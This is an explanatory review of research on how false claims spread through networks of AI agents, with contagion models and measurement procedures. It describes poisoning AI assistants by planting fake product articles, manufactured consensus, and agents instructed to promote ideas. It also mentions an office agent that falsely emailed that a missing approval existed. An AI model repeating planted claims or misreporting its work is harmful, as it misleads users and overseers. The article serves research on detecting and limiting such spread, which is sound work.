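# How Misinformation Spreads Through Networks of AI Agents: Measuring the Effects of Connections, Literacy and Speed

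## What it means for a false claim to spread between AI agents

AI agents are programs built on large language models that receive messages and then reply or act on their own. Many read text that other agents wrote, so a false statement that one agent accepts can spread to others. A Chinese television investigation from March 2026 provides a small, well-documented example of how such a claim gets into an AI system.

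For its annual consumer-rights programme on 15 March, the state broadcaster CCTV had an industry insider show its reporters how companies influence the answers of AI assistants. The most detailed account is CCTV's own, published by Huanqiu as *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* (roughly, "Are AI models being poisoned?"). The insider bought marketing software on a shopping site, invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, and entered absurd specifications such as "quantum entanglement sensing". The software wrote more than ten promotional articles with fictitious user feedback and posted two. Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9 by name. The model repeated the specifications and recommended the wristband for older users. Over three days, the software posted eleven more articles: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and a "user review". The insider then asked for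 a good health wristband without naming one, and two models placed the Apollo-9 high among their suggestions.

CCTV staged the demonstration, as the China Media Project (2026) points out, but firms do openly sell such software, at 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about 520 to 4,765 US dollars) for three months. They market it as generative engine optimization, which means publishing text to change what AI models retrieve and recommend. It is unclear how far the case generalises, because CCTV did not name the models. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that ByteDance said the software had no effect on its Doubao chatbot, and that Alibaba said much the same about the core reasoning of its Qwen model. The second query also differed from the first in its wording as well as in the number of articles online, so the demonstration does not show whether two articles would have been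 enough for an unprompted recommendation.

### Agents and the three channels

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a textbook definition of an agent as an entity that acts on its environment to reach goals, given its beliefs about that environment. It adds that philosophers dispute whether AI systems have justified beliefs at all. A simpler definition is enough for studying spread. An agent is a language model that receives messages, may keep a memory, and acts or replies on its own. It counts as contaminated when it accepts, uses or passes on a particular false claim, according to a test that the experimenter fixes in advance. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses "belief" only as an engineering term for commitments that a system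 stores and acts on.

A claim can travel through direct messages, an agent's own memory, or shared pages that other agents later search. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system that combines all three. In each round, an agent searches a simulated web, reads its neighbours' latest messages, consults its memory, and states whether it accepts the claim, rejects it or is uncertain. It then updates its memory and, if it accepted the claim, publishes an article supporting it.

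False claims spread most directly through messages, even when no agent is lying. *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* (Athni, 2026) describes a hypothetical emergency department where one agent reads X-rays and mislabels a complex fracture as a simple one. A second agent uses that label to set room priorities, and a third allocates staff and equipment. Both treat the label as accurate, so their decisions seem to confirm each other.

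In the system of Yu and colleagues, each agent's memory is a private running summary of what it received and concluded. Because the summary includes the agent's interpretation of the evidence, a claim the agent accepted can keep shaping its answers after it can no longer see the original messages. Li and colleagues warn that an error stored this way can resurface later and appear to corroborate itself.

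The false claim about the wristband spread through shared web pages. Many chatbots fetch fresh pages before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Yao Jinxin, a researcher quoted by the World Internet Conference (2026), describes planted articles as "contaminating the materials it consults" rather than rewriting the AI's brain. Unlike messages, pages are available to any agent that searches, even one that has no contact with the author, and they stay up after the author stops posting. A day after the broadcast, some users were still receiving recommendations for the Apollo-9, although most chatbots later corrected their answers, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026).

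In CCTV's account, the assistants only answered a person's questions. If they had also published the claims they accepted, their output would have been among the pages that other assistants consult, and the false claim could have kept spreading without the marketing software. Many agents already publish their output.

### Moltbook, and what kind of evidence agents provide

Moltbook is a Reddit-like discussion site where AI agents write the posts and comments. It opened in January 2026, and Meta announced its purchase that March. People create agents with OpenClaw, software that runs on their own computers, and direct them to join (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments there from about 185,000 active agents.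 Athni reports that when a post contained a misleading statement, agents reinforced it in their replies.

It is less clear how much of this activity comes from the agents. Critics attribute many of the most sensational threads to human prompting. Esteban Ponce de León of the DFR Lab worries that people can spread their own narratives through agents while hiding the human origin (RMIT, *The Repost #09*, 2026). This makes false claims harder to trace, because a post repeating a claim from another agent looks like one the agent's owner told it to write.

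*MoltNet* (2026) describes the site as a move from simulation to naturally occurring communities of agents. This points to a distinction that matters for every experiment in this field, between using agents as stand-ins for people and studying them as a system in their own right. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) takes the first approach. It has agents play the users of a social network and uses their simulated sharing to help detect fake news early. Researchers doing such work hope that if agents can emulate humans, they may serve in place of real participants, which *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) calls the substitution thesis. Other researchers take the second approach because agents now exchange information with each other, with real consequences whether or not people would behave the same way. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) argues for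 this approach without claiming that agents form societies in the human sense.

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, set out the main objection to the first use. Developers tune and check role-playing agents for plausible talk, but an agent can produce a convincing transcript while making decisions quite differently from a person. Small changes in the wording of its role can then shift the result. This objection is much weaker when the agents themselves are the subject, because they don't need to resemble people. But Li and Tao also argue that the order in which agents act, the information they start with and the rules for what each one sees can dominate the outcome. Those choices matter just as much in a study of agents as agents, and a description of the system is incomplete without them.

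One experiment can provide evidence about both AI agents and people. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how readily a small language model accepts a claim as more of its peers endorse it. The result is direct evidence about that model under the instructions it was given, but using it as evidence about people would require a comparison with people.

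### A network of six agents

Researchers represent a population of agents as a *graph*. Each agent is a *node*, and a *link* joins two nodes when messages can pass between them. For example, six agents, A to F, might have seven two-way links: A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D, D–E, D–F and E–F. These form two triangles joined by the link C–D.

An agent's *degree* is the number of other agents it is directly linked to. C and D have degree 3 and the other four have degree 2. On many platforms links run one way, because one agent reads another's posts but the second doesn't read the first's. An agent's in-degree is then the number of agents that send to it, which affects its chance of receiving a false claim. Its out-degree is the number that receive from it, which affects how much damage it can do afterwards.

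*Topology* means the overall pattern of links. If all six agents were linked to one another, each would have degree 5 and a claim could reach everyone in one step. If they formed a ring, each would have degree 2. Agent A also has degree 2 in the two triangles, but there its neighbours B and C are linked to each other, while in the ring no agent's neighbours are. *Clustering* is the tendency of an agent's neighbours to be linked to each other.

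Now let A hold a false claim at the outset, say that the Apollo-9 exists. A is the *seed*, the point where the claim enters the network. (A document can be a seed too, as the planted articles were.) In every round each contaminated agent sends the claim to all its neighbours, and each occasion on which an agent receives it is one *exposure*. The spread might run like this:

| Round | Clean agents that receive the claim | What they do | Contaminated so far |
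|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | | A |
| 1 | B and C | both accept | A, B, C |
| 2 | D | accepts | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | E and F | E accepts, F rejects | A, B, C, D, E |

*Reach* is the share of initially clean agents that are contaminated at the end of the observation. Five agents started clean and four of them ended contaminated, so the reach is 80%. The calculation excludes the seed because it held the claim from the start. Yu and colleagues also exclude the agents they instructed to promote the claim.

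The *reproduction number*, R, is a term from epidemiology for the average number of new agents that each contaminated agent contaminates early in the spread. In the example, A contaminated two agents and C contaminated one. B contaminated none because both of its neighbours already held the claim, not because it was careful. The average over these first three agents is therefore 1. In a large network, each wave of contamination tends to be bigger than the last if R is above 1, and the claim tends to die out if R is below 1. Six agents are too few for such a forecast.

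### One exposure or several

In the table, a single exposure was enough for B, C, D and E. This is *simple contagion*, in which each exposure acts independently and any one may be enough, as with a cold. *Complex contagion* needs reinforcement from several neighbours.

Suppose instead that each of the six agents accepts the claim only when two of its neighbours endorse it. If A is the only seed, the claim doesn't spread, however often A repeats it, because B and C each have only one contaminated neighbour. If A and B are both seeds, C has two contaminated neighbours and accepts the claim. D still has only one, so the spread stops at the link between the triangles, and the reach is one of the four agents that weren't seeds.

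The effect of a link therefore depends on the kind of spread. A simple contagion can cross into the second triangle through C–D alone, but a complex one cannot. B–C makes no difference to the simple contagion, which has already reached both ends through A, but it supplies the second endorsement that the complex one requires. This is why clustering can help a complex contagion spread. Banerjee and Moghaddas note from earlier research that this advantage is limited to cases where acceptance is very unlikely without reinforcement and very likely with it. They also found in their own tests that language-model agents differ in how much reinforcement they need. Agents with credulous instructions accepted a claim from a single peer, while others needed several.

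If C publishes an article and D finds it by searching, D now has both a message and a page supporting the claim, and may treat them as two endorsements although both trace back to C. Li and colleagues describe a deliberate version, called manufactured consensus, in which coordinated agents make a claim appear to have support from independent sources. CCTV's insider worked on the same principle, and told the reporters that there had to be many articles, written from different angles, so that a model could check them against one another.

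### Why a count of contaminated agents does not identify the cause

Many agents in a network may end up contaminated for three obvious reasons. They may have had many *connections*, and so many possible senders of the claim. They may have had poor *literacy*, meaning little ability to tell true information from false. Or the claim may have moved at high *speed*, so that agents received it repeatedly before the observation ended or a correction arrived. Speed is hard to separate from the other two because it partly depends on them. A claim moves faster among agents that have more connections and accept it more readily.

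Low literacy, more connections and faster messages can each lead to almost the same risk of contamination. Suppose three agents are observed over the same hour, and each exposure acts independently. The first has one contaminated neighbour, receives the claim once, and accepts claims of this kind half the time, so its risk is 50%. The second accepts such claims only one time in five, but it has three contaminated neighbours and each sends the claim once. Its chance of resisting all three exposures is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which leaves a risk of 49%. The third has the same acceptance rate as the second and only one contaminated neighbour, but messages on its network move three times as fast, so it also receives the claim three times and has a risk of 49%.

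In a thousand agents of each kind, an observer would expect to count about 500, 488 and 488 contaminated at the end of the hour, and could not work out the cause from those figures. The cause matters to anyone trying to intervene, because removing two contaminated neighbours would cut the second agent's risk to 20%, but neither of the other agents has two contaminated neighbours to remove.

To tell the cases apart, researchers need a record of every exposure, including its sender and time. They also need a separate test of each agent on both true and false claims, because an agent that rejects everything would never be contaminated but still couldn't tell true from false.

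## Deciding when an agent counts as contaminated

Two tests can give very different counts of contaminated agents for the same conversation. The table lists five possible tests, roughly from loosest to strictest.

| The agent... | Example | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| repeats the claim | It tells a neighbour, "A says the Apollo-9 has quantum sensors" | Tracing who received the claim |
| says it accepts the claim | It tells the group that the sensors are real | Judging what readers will take from the conversation |
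| gives the claim as a private answer | It says the same when no other agent can see the reply | Finding out which agents the claim has changed |
| stores the claim as its own view | Its memory file lists the sensors as a fact | Predicting whether contamination will outlast the conversation |
| acts on the claim | It orders the wristband for a user | Estimating harm |

The order is only rough, since an agent can act on a claim it never mentioned. Repetition is the easiest to test because a program can search for the words. But the search also picks up agents that quote the claim to refute it, and it misses agents that accept it silently. Repetition works better for tracing exposure, because the neighbour receives the claim whether or not the sender accepts it.

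### Public statements and private answers

A transcript of what agents say to each other can miss most of the contamination. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss one factual question for 16 rounds. In some runs, one or three of them had instructions to keep arguing for the same plausible false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the other agents the question separately and kept the reply out of the chat. A language model labelled each private reply as true, false, mixed or uncertain, and each public message by whether it endorsed, rejected, hedged on or ignored the false answer. The study covered six models and 143 questions from three datasets, and all ten agents in a run used the same model.

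When no agent argued for the false answer, 0.6% of agents gave it privately at the end. A single advocate raised that to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. In the runs with three advocates, the other agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of the turns they took after hearing it, but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. Of the turns with a false private answer, 34.3% also contained a public endorsement, so only about a third of them were visible in the transcript. In most of the rest, the agent ignored the claim or hedged. One agent privately gave the wrong birthplace for Jan van de Cappelle both before and after a round in which it only asked the group why sources disagreed.

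The private question came at the end of each round, so an agent might have changed its answer only after it spoke. This explains little of the gap, because in 87.7% of the turns with a false private answer, the agent had already given that answer before the round. The wording of the question matters more. Agents had to answer using their knowledge and what the group had discussed, so some may have just reported the discussion. When Huang and colleagues asked a sample of the same agents what they themselves believed, 86.4% of the false answers stayed false, and the share of contaminated agents fell from 58.8% to 53.1%. The share fell more for one model, Gemma, from 69.8% to 54.8%.

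*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reduce this dependence on wording. It treats a belief as a hidden quantity that researchers estimate from a model's answers to many prompts. Among the prompts tested, those asking for a probability measured belief relatively well, especially in highly capable models. It therefore makes sense to question an agent in at least two wordings, and to ask how likely the claim is to be true as well as asking for a direct answer.

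Agents can also publicly endorse a view that they privately oppose. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) placed 20 agents in a discussion of a group norm and gave 16 of them private views against it. Across eight models, 64% to 94% conformed in public. A test based on public statements would count most of those agents as converted. However, the private views came from the experimenters' instructions, so the result may not apply to facts that a model learned in training.

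Huang and colleagues suggest an explanation from research on people, where majorities tend to produce public agreement without private change, while persistent minorities shift private judgement more than public behaviour. This fits their experiment, in which three of the ten agents were advocates. But the explanation remains a guess for language models, because no experiment here varied the size of the majority while recording both public and private answers.

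An agent that gives a false answer may still carry traces of its earlier, correct reasoning. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The agent first answered correctly, and then scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. When the agent switched to the peers' answer, the researchers decoded its internal activity at the point where the new answer began, to look for the original country, Spain. In three of four models, the original intermediate step appeared among the top 100 decoded words more often than an unrelated one, by 85, 22 and 24 percentage points. In the fourth, the difference was only 3 points unless the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer.

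Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief. Agents that gave in also carried traces of the country behind their peers' answer, so the reading doesn't show which answer the agent believes. It also requires access to the model's internals. For a study of spread, an agent that gives the false answer should count as contaminated regardless of its internal activity, because its answer is what other agents and users receive.

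### Memory and action

An agent's private answer may disappear when the conversation ends, so *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked at what agents chose to keep. The paper defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to pass it on. In one set-up, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them had instructions to promote an idea. The ideas tested ranged from a love of whales to harmful ideologies. At the end, the researchers warned the agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them one more turn to write in their memory files. A judge model scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection.

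For the whale idea, an agent scored 1 if it only passed on a story it had heard, 2 if it made its own arguments, and 3 if it took up the cause independently, for example by proposing conservation measures. A factual claim needs a simpler rule, based on whether the agent states the claim as its own view ("the Apollo-9 has quantum sensors") or only records what another agent said ("A says the Apollo-9 has quantum sensors").

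Papadopoulos and colleagues had tried two other methods. Judging the whole transcript gave noisy results because agents sometimes wrote as if they had adopted the idea when they hadn't. Asking questions after the session failed with some models, which responded with surprise to a question in place of the next step of their work. Private questions may therefore suit agents holding a discussion better than agents in the middle of a task.

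The memory test has gaps too. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, wrote nothing to memory in one condition, apparently because it lacked the skill, so researchers should record an empty file separately from a clean one. Where an agent stores the idea also affects whether it spreads. In a second set-up, agents met in pairs and lost their context between meetings. Agents that had saved the idea in a file that loads automatically into their instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time. Those that had saved it elsewhere did so 17% of the time, mostly because they didn't try to pass it on.

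An agent's actions are the sign of contamination that needs the least interpretation. When the idea called for a specific action, Papadopoulos and colleagues checked whether the agent had done it and had saved instructions to pass it on. But an agent can only act on a claim when it has the chance, and a wrong action is weak evidence of a wrong belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which studied agents moving through simple text-based worlds, suggests that agents sometimes fail because of how they turn information into action, even when they have the information they need.

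*EAIR* (2026), a study of agents doing office work, includes a case where an agent recognised that a required approval was missing and later sent an email claiming that the approval existed. The email contains the false claim, but only the earlier handoffs show how it formed. Of 150 runs of this kind, 96 showed signs that information had drifted. In 60 of those, something stopped the drift before it reached the customer, so checking only what customers received would have missed them.

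An agent's private answer is the best main test for a study of who comes to accept a false claim. Researchers can collect it every round, and it identifies agents that accept the claim without saying so publicly. Researchers should also record public messages, because these expose other agents to the claim, and check memory and action at the end.

### When the claim changes along the way

All five tests depend on the claim staying the same as it spreads, but agents reword what they pass on. One response is to measure contamination by degree. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) sent ten short news articles through chains of 30 rewrites. The agents were copies of GPT-4o playing 21 characters, such as a medical expert or a young parent. After every rewrite, an auditor model checked whether the text still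 correctly answered ten factual questions. The *misinformation index* is the number of questions, from 0 to 10, that the text no longer answered correctly.

Maurya and colleagues averaged the index over each chain. They labelled chains with an average of up to 1 "factual error", those above 1 and up to 3 "lie", and those above 3 "propaganda". The "propaganda" label applied to 66 of 210 chains when one character did all the rewriting, compared with 179 of 210 when characters were mixed at random.

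Those labels are too strong for what the index measures. A rewrite that leaves out four facts and gets the other six right scores 4, the same as one that falsifies four facts. A chain of rewrites with four omissions each would count as propaganda even if it contained no false statements. Some of the characters also had instructions to slant the article, so part of the loss comes from agents following their prompts.

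Omission is probably a large part of it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash relay the important parts of a 195-word news article 100 times, and tracked 26 details in it. On average, 8.8 details (34%) survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 relays. The text shrank to about 50 words, which suggests the agents deleted details rather than replacing them. The name of the city always survived, but half the hedges were gone after one relay, and quotations were lost almost as quickly.

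Losing a hedge can matter more than losing a fact. Suppose an agent writes that "a blog claims, without evidence, that the Apollo-9 has quantum sensors". If the next agent shortens this to "the Apollo-9 has quantum sensors", a false claim has entered the network even though the first agent never accepted it. Relaying does not always add confidence, though. In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, hedged texts became more assertive and very assertive ones became less so, until all of them expressed moderate confidence. Confidence would therefore rise most for a rumour that starts out clearly marked as doubtful.

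To separate these kinds of change, Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, checked whether each retelling implied the original claim and whether the original implied the retelling. If both are true, the two claims are equivalent. If only the retelling implies the original, the agent has added something. They passed claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted through five agents, which either all used the same small model or each used a different one.

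| Retelling compared with the original | One model, after five agents | Five models, after five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| Expanded (keeps the claim and adds to it) | 14.7% | 28.9% |
| Contracted (keeps only part of it) | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Contradicted | 11.4% | 20.7% |
| Lost (neither kept nor contradicted) | 7.4% | 12.3% |

Equivalent and expanded retellings both contain the whole claim. Together they make up 77% of the results with one model and 60% with five. Counting only equivalent retellings, which are 31% of the five-model results, would greatly understate how often the claim survived. The five models always worked in the same order, so the larger changes could come from mixing models or from the particular models near the end.

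Papadopoulos and colleagues found that some ideas kept spreading at about the same rate over ten meetings while their content became milder. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which versions of a claim count as contamination. For a false factual claim, the simplest rule is to count a retelling only if it still implies the original false answer.

### A recording procedure

The procedure starts with one checkable claim, phrased as a question with one true answer and one chosen false answer. The agents should usually know the true answer and almost never give the false one unprompted. Huang and colleagues kept only questions to which a screening model gave the false answer at most 5% of the time. A claim about the Apollo-9 would be a poor choice, because an agent that has never heard of it has no correct answer to abandon.

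Each agent then answers the question several times before any contact. These baseline answers should not appear in its later conversation, because seeing them can change the result. In Ni and Zou's experiment, one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, conformed to its peers on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when the researchers hid that answer.

After every round, the researcher asks the question privately again and gives each agent one of four codes:

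- *Clean*: it gives the true answer and has not received a correction.
- *Uncertain*: it gives no definite answer, or gives both.
- *Contaminated*: it gives the false answer.
- *Corrected*: it rejects the false answer after a correction, whether or not it had accepted it before.

Uncertain agents need their own code because counting them as clean would hide an effect of the claim, and counting them as contaminated would exaggerate it. Corrected agents also need their own code because they may respond differently to the next exposure, and many models of spread treat them as a separate group. The researcher also records the sender's public stance for each exposure.

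An invented run with four agents from the earlier network illustrates this. The links are A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D. The question, from Huang and colleagues' set, is who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*. The true answer is John Wyndham and the false one is Muriel Spark. A is the seed, and in every round it tells B and C that Spark wrote the book.

| Round | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | Clean: answers Wyndham | Clean: answers Wyndham | Clean: answers Wyndham |
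| 1 | Contaminated: asks A for a source, but privately answers Spark | Uncertain: writes nothing, and privately names both authors | Clean: receives nothing, and answers Wyndham |
| 2 | Contaminated: discusses the plot, and privately answers Spark | Contaminated: tells D that A credits Spark, and privately answers Spark | Clean: receives the claim from C, but privately answers Wyndham |
| 3 | Contaminated: writes nothing, and privately answers Spark | Corrected: hears from D that Wyndham wrote it, and privately answers Wyndham | Clean: tells C the true answer, and privately answers Wyndham |

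Only B is contaminated at the end, so the reach is one in three, although two agents were contaminated at some point. None of them endorsed the claim in a message, so a count based on public statements would be zero. A search for repetition would find only C, which no longer accepts the claim. C's message in round 2 still counts as an exposure for D, even though C only reported what A had said. C and D would get the same code after round 3 if there were no separate code for corrected agents. The researcher could then read B's memory file and ask B to compile a list of Wyndham's novels, to find out whether B's answer lasts and affects its work.

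## Choosing a model of the spread

Researchers need a model to infer the causes of contamination from recorded answers. The choice of model affects their conclusions, even about whether more connections put an agent at risk.

### One agent and its neighbours

Suppose a clean agent has k neighbours. Each is contaminated with probability x, and a contaminated neighbour sends the claim once. Suppose also that each exposure independently contaminates the agent with probability q, the adoption probability. A given neighbour then contaminates the agent with probability qx. The probability that none of the k neighbours does so is (1 − qx)^k, so the agent's risk of contamination is 1 − (1 − qx)^k.

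If x = 0.1 and q = 1/3, the risk is about 7% for an agent with two neighbours and 29% for an agent with ten. Under this rule, an extra link can only raise the risk, because it adds a possible sender.

Now suppose the agent accepts the claim once 30% of its neighbours do. If it has two neighbours, one contaminated neighbour is enough, and the chance of having at least one is 19%. If it has ten, it needs three, and the chance of having at least three is only 7%, so more connections now lower its risk.

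This happens because an agent's neighbours are a sample of the network. When 10% of all agents hold the claim, the share among ten neighbours rarely reaches 30%, but an agent with two neighbours passes that level if just one of them holds the claim. Once the claim is common, having more neighbours makes an agent more likely to reach 30%. If half of all agents hold the claim, the share among ten neighbours will almost always reach 30%, while an agent with two neighbours still has a one-in-four chance that neither holds it.

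| Share of neighbours contaminated (x) | Independent exposures, 2 neighbours | Independent exposures, 10 neighbours | 30% threshold, 2 neighbours | 30% threshold, 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29% | 19% | 7% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% | 51% | 62% |
| 50% | 31% | 84% | 75% | 95% |

Under the threshold rule, the agent with ten neighbours becomes the more vulnerable one when x passes about 23%.

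A clean neighbour has no effect under independent exposures, but it counts against the claim under a threshold set as a share. Most extra neighbours are clean while the claim is rare, so under a share threshold they tend to lower an agent's risk. If the threshold is instead a fixed number, such as three endorsing neighbours, extra connections raise the risk, from zero with two neighbours to 7% with ten. Banerjee and Moghaddas don't establish which kind of threshold language models use, because they always told an agent how many of ten peers had accepted the claim, and their network simulations converted the share of contaminated neighbours into a count out of ten.

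Both calculations also assume that neighbours become contaminated independently, but in a clustered network they tend to be contaminated together. In the extreme case, where an agent's ten neighbours are either all contaminated (10% of the time) or all clean, the risk is about 10% under both rules. It may therefore be impossible to tell the two rules apart using data from tightly clustered groups.

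Researchers who study human networks call the standard versions of these rules the independent cascade and linear threshold models. *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (Krishna, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) notes that in both models, a person who accepts a claim never changes state again. AI agents do receive corrections, so a model of a whole network needs to let them drop a claim they have accepted.

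### SEICS, a model with correction

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, adapted a model of epidemics to follow one false claim through a network of language-model agents. Its name, SEICS, lists the states an agent can pass through:

- *Susceptible (S)*: the claim is absent from the agent's current record of messages, and the agent retains no correction.
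- *Exposed (E)*: the agent has received the claim but has not asserted it or passed it on.
- *Infectious (I)*: the agent asserts, uses or passes on the claim as true.
- *Corrected (C)*: the agent explicitly rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it.

The last S is there because a corrected agent can lose its correction and become susceptible again.

Researchers assign these states from agents' messages, not their private answers. An agent that gives the false answer privately but says nothing to other agents counts only as exposed in SEICS, although a private-answer test would count it as contaminated. To use private answers, a researcher would have to split the contaminated agents into those that pass the claim on and those that don't.

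Six rates determine how quickly agents move between states. A rate is the expected number of events per unit of time, so an adoption rate of 2 per hour means an exposed agent that could not leave the exposed state any other way would adopt the claim after half an hour on average.

| Rate | Move | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| λ | S to E | Messages carrying the claim arrive |
| σ | E to I | The agent adopts the claim |
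| r (ν in the paper) | E to C | The agent rejects the claim before passing it on |
| γ | I to C | The agent gives up the claim after a correction |
| v | S to C | The agent checks the claim before receiving it |
| ω | C to S | The agent loses the correction |

The exposure rate λ depends on the agent's neighbours. The model multiplies the rate at which each possible sender's messages reach the agent (T) by the probability that the sender is infectious, then adds up the results.

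Let s, e, x and c be the probabilities that an agent is in each of the four states. They change over time as follows:

- change in s = −λs − vs + ωc
- change in e = λs − σe − re
- change in x = σe − γx
- change in c = re + γx + vs − ωc

Each term appears twice, with a minus sign for the state that agents leave and a plus sign for the state they enter. For example, λs is the flow of susceptible agents that receive the claim, so it lowers s and raises e by the same amount.

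### When a new claim takes off

To find out whether a newly planted claim will grow, Niu and colleagues start with a network that doesn't contain it. Every agent is either susceptible or corrected, and equal numbers move in each direction between those states, so vs = ωc. Because s and c add to 1, the susceptible share is ω / (v + ω). If agents check claims at v = 0.1 per hour and lose corrections at ω = 0.3 per hour, 75% are susceptible.

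An exposed agent either adopts the claim, at rate σ, or rejects it, at rate r. It adopts with probability σ / (σ + r), which is 40% if σ is 2 per hour and r is 3 per hour. The chance that one exposure contaminates an agent is then q = 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

An infectious agent stays infectious for an average time of 1/γ. If it sends the claim over each link at rate T, the expected number of exposures per link is τ = T/γ. With 1.5 messages per hour and an average of one hour before correction, τ is 1.5. Each infectious agent therefore causes an expected 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 new contaminations per link.

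Agents can differ in all these respects, so the general model calculates this number for every pair of agents. It places the results in a matrix, with a row for each receiver and a column for each sender. The reproduction number R is the matrix's *spectral radius*, the factor by which contamination eventually multiplies from one generation to the next. If all agents have the same q and all links the same τ, the formula becomes

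R = qτρ(A)

where A is the matrix that records which agents are linked, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius.

The quantity ρ(A) measures how much the network multiplies messages. If every recipient of a chain letter copied it to all its neighbours, including the sender, ρ(A) would be the long-run growth factor per round in the number of letters. If every agent has k neighbours, ρ(A) is exactly k. If some have more than others, it lies between the average degree and the highest degree. A star with one hub and nine outer agents has an average degree of 1.8, but its ρ(A) is 3, because every letter reaches the hub every second round and the hub copies it nine times.

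For the six-agent networks described earlier, with qτ = 0.45, the results are:

| Network | Average degree | ρ(A) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Two triangles joined by a link | 2.33 | 2.41 | 1.09 |
| All agents linked | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |

Niu and colleagues proved that in their equations, R = 1 is the exact boundary between a claim dying out and growing. Real networks have no such sharp boundary, because a claim can die out by chance even when R is above 1. The team simulated 32 agents and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven different agents became infectious. With q = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when R was 0.64 and in only 19.6% when it was 1.2.

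R also tends to be too high in small or sparse networks. In a ring, an agent that has just received the claim has only one clean neighbour, because the other one sent it, but ρ(A) counts both. The equations have the same kind of error because they treat the states of neighbouring agents as independent.

### Where literacy, connections and speed enter

Literacy mainly lowers q, by raising v or r. An agent that checks claims in advance has a higher v, and one that recognises a false claim when it arrives has a higher r. Literacy can also lower τ, because an agent that responds to corrections sooner has less time to pass the claim on. But SEICS models only the spread of a false claim, so it can't distinguish literacy from a habit of rejecting everything.

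Connections affect R through ρ(A) if each new link carries as many messages as the existing ones. This assumption suits agents that post publicly, because a post can reach another reader without extra work for its author. An agent that writes to each recipient separately may be limited to a fixed total number of messages, so more recipients means fewer messages for each. Niu and colleagues showed that R then equals qb, where b is the total number of exposures an infectious agent causes before it is corrected. The number and pattern of links do not appear in this formula, but they still had some effect in the simulations, where the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 16% to 28% across different degrees even though R was always 1.2.

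R depends only on the ratios between rates, so doubling every rate in the model makes the claim spread twice as fast without changing R. A claim that spreads quickly may therefore not spread far. But if messages become twice as frequent while corrections take as long as before, R doubles, because each infectious agent sends the claim twice as many times before it is corrected.

SEICS leaves out two effects that matter for AI agents. In the model, repeated exposures don't reinforce each other, so a fifth endorsement is no more persuasive than the first. Corrected agents also don't correct others, because the correction rates don't depend on how many neighbours know the truth. SEICS therefore can't represent what happened in the four-agent run described earlier, where C gave up the false answer because D told it the true one. Krishna and colleagues model true and false information spreading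 at the same time, but they tested their model on people.

### Averaging, with one agent that never updates

A different family of models gives each agent a degree of belief between 0 and 1 instead of a state. In the DeGroot model, the oldest of these, every agent repeatedly replaces its belief with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' beliefs. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull back towards the agent's initial belief. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied it to language-model agents. In words, their update rule is:

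new belief = g × initial belief + (1 − g) × [a × current belief + (1 − a) × weighted average of neighbours' beliefs]

Here g is the agent's attachment to its initial belief, and a is the weight it gives to its current one. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini explains the idea with the example of a neighbour who never stops claiming that you make noise at night, even though others disagree at first.

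Suppose one agent is certain of a false claim and never updates, while all the others start with a belief of 0 and have no attachment to it (g = 0). In each round, every other agent gives the stubborn agent a weight of 0.1, so the gap between their beliefs and the stubborn agent's shrinks by a tenth. About half of the gap has closed after seven rounds (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48), and 90% has closed after 22. However many other agents there are, they all end up with the stubborn agent's belief because they have no attachment to their starting belief. If agents divide their attention equally, more connections give the stubborn agent a smaller weight, but this only delays the result.

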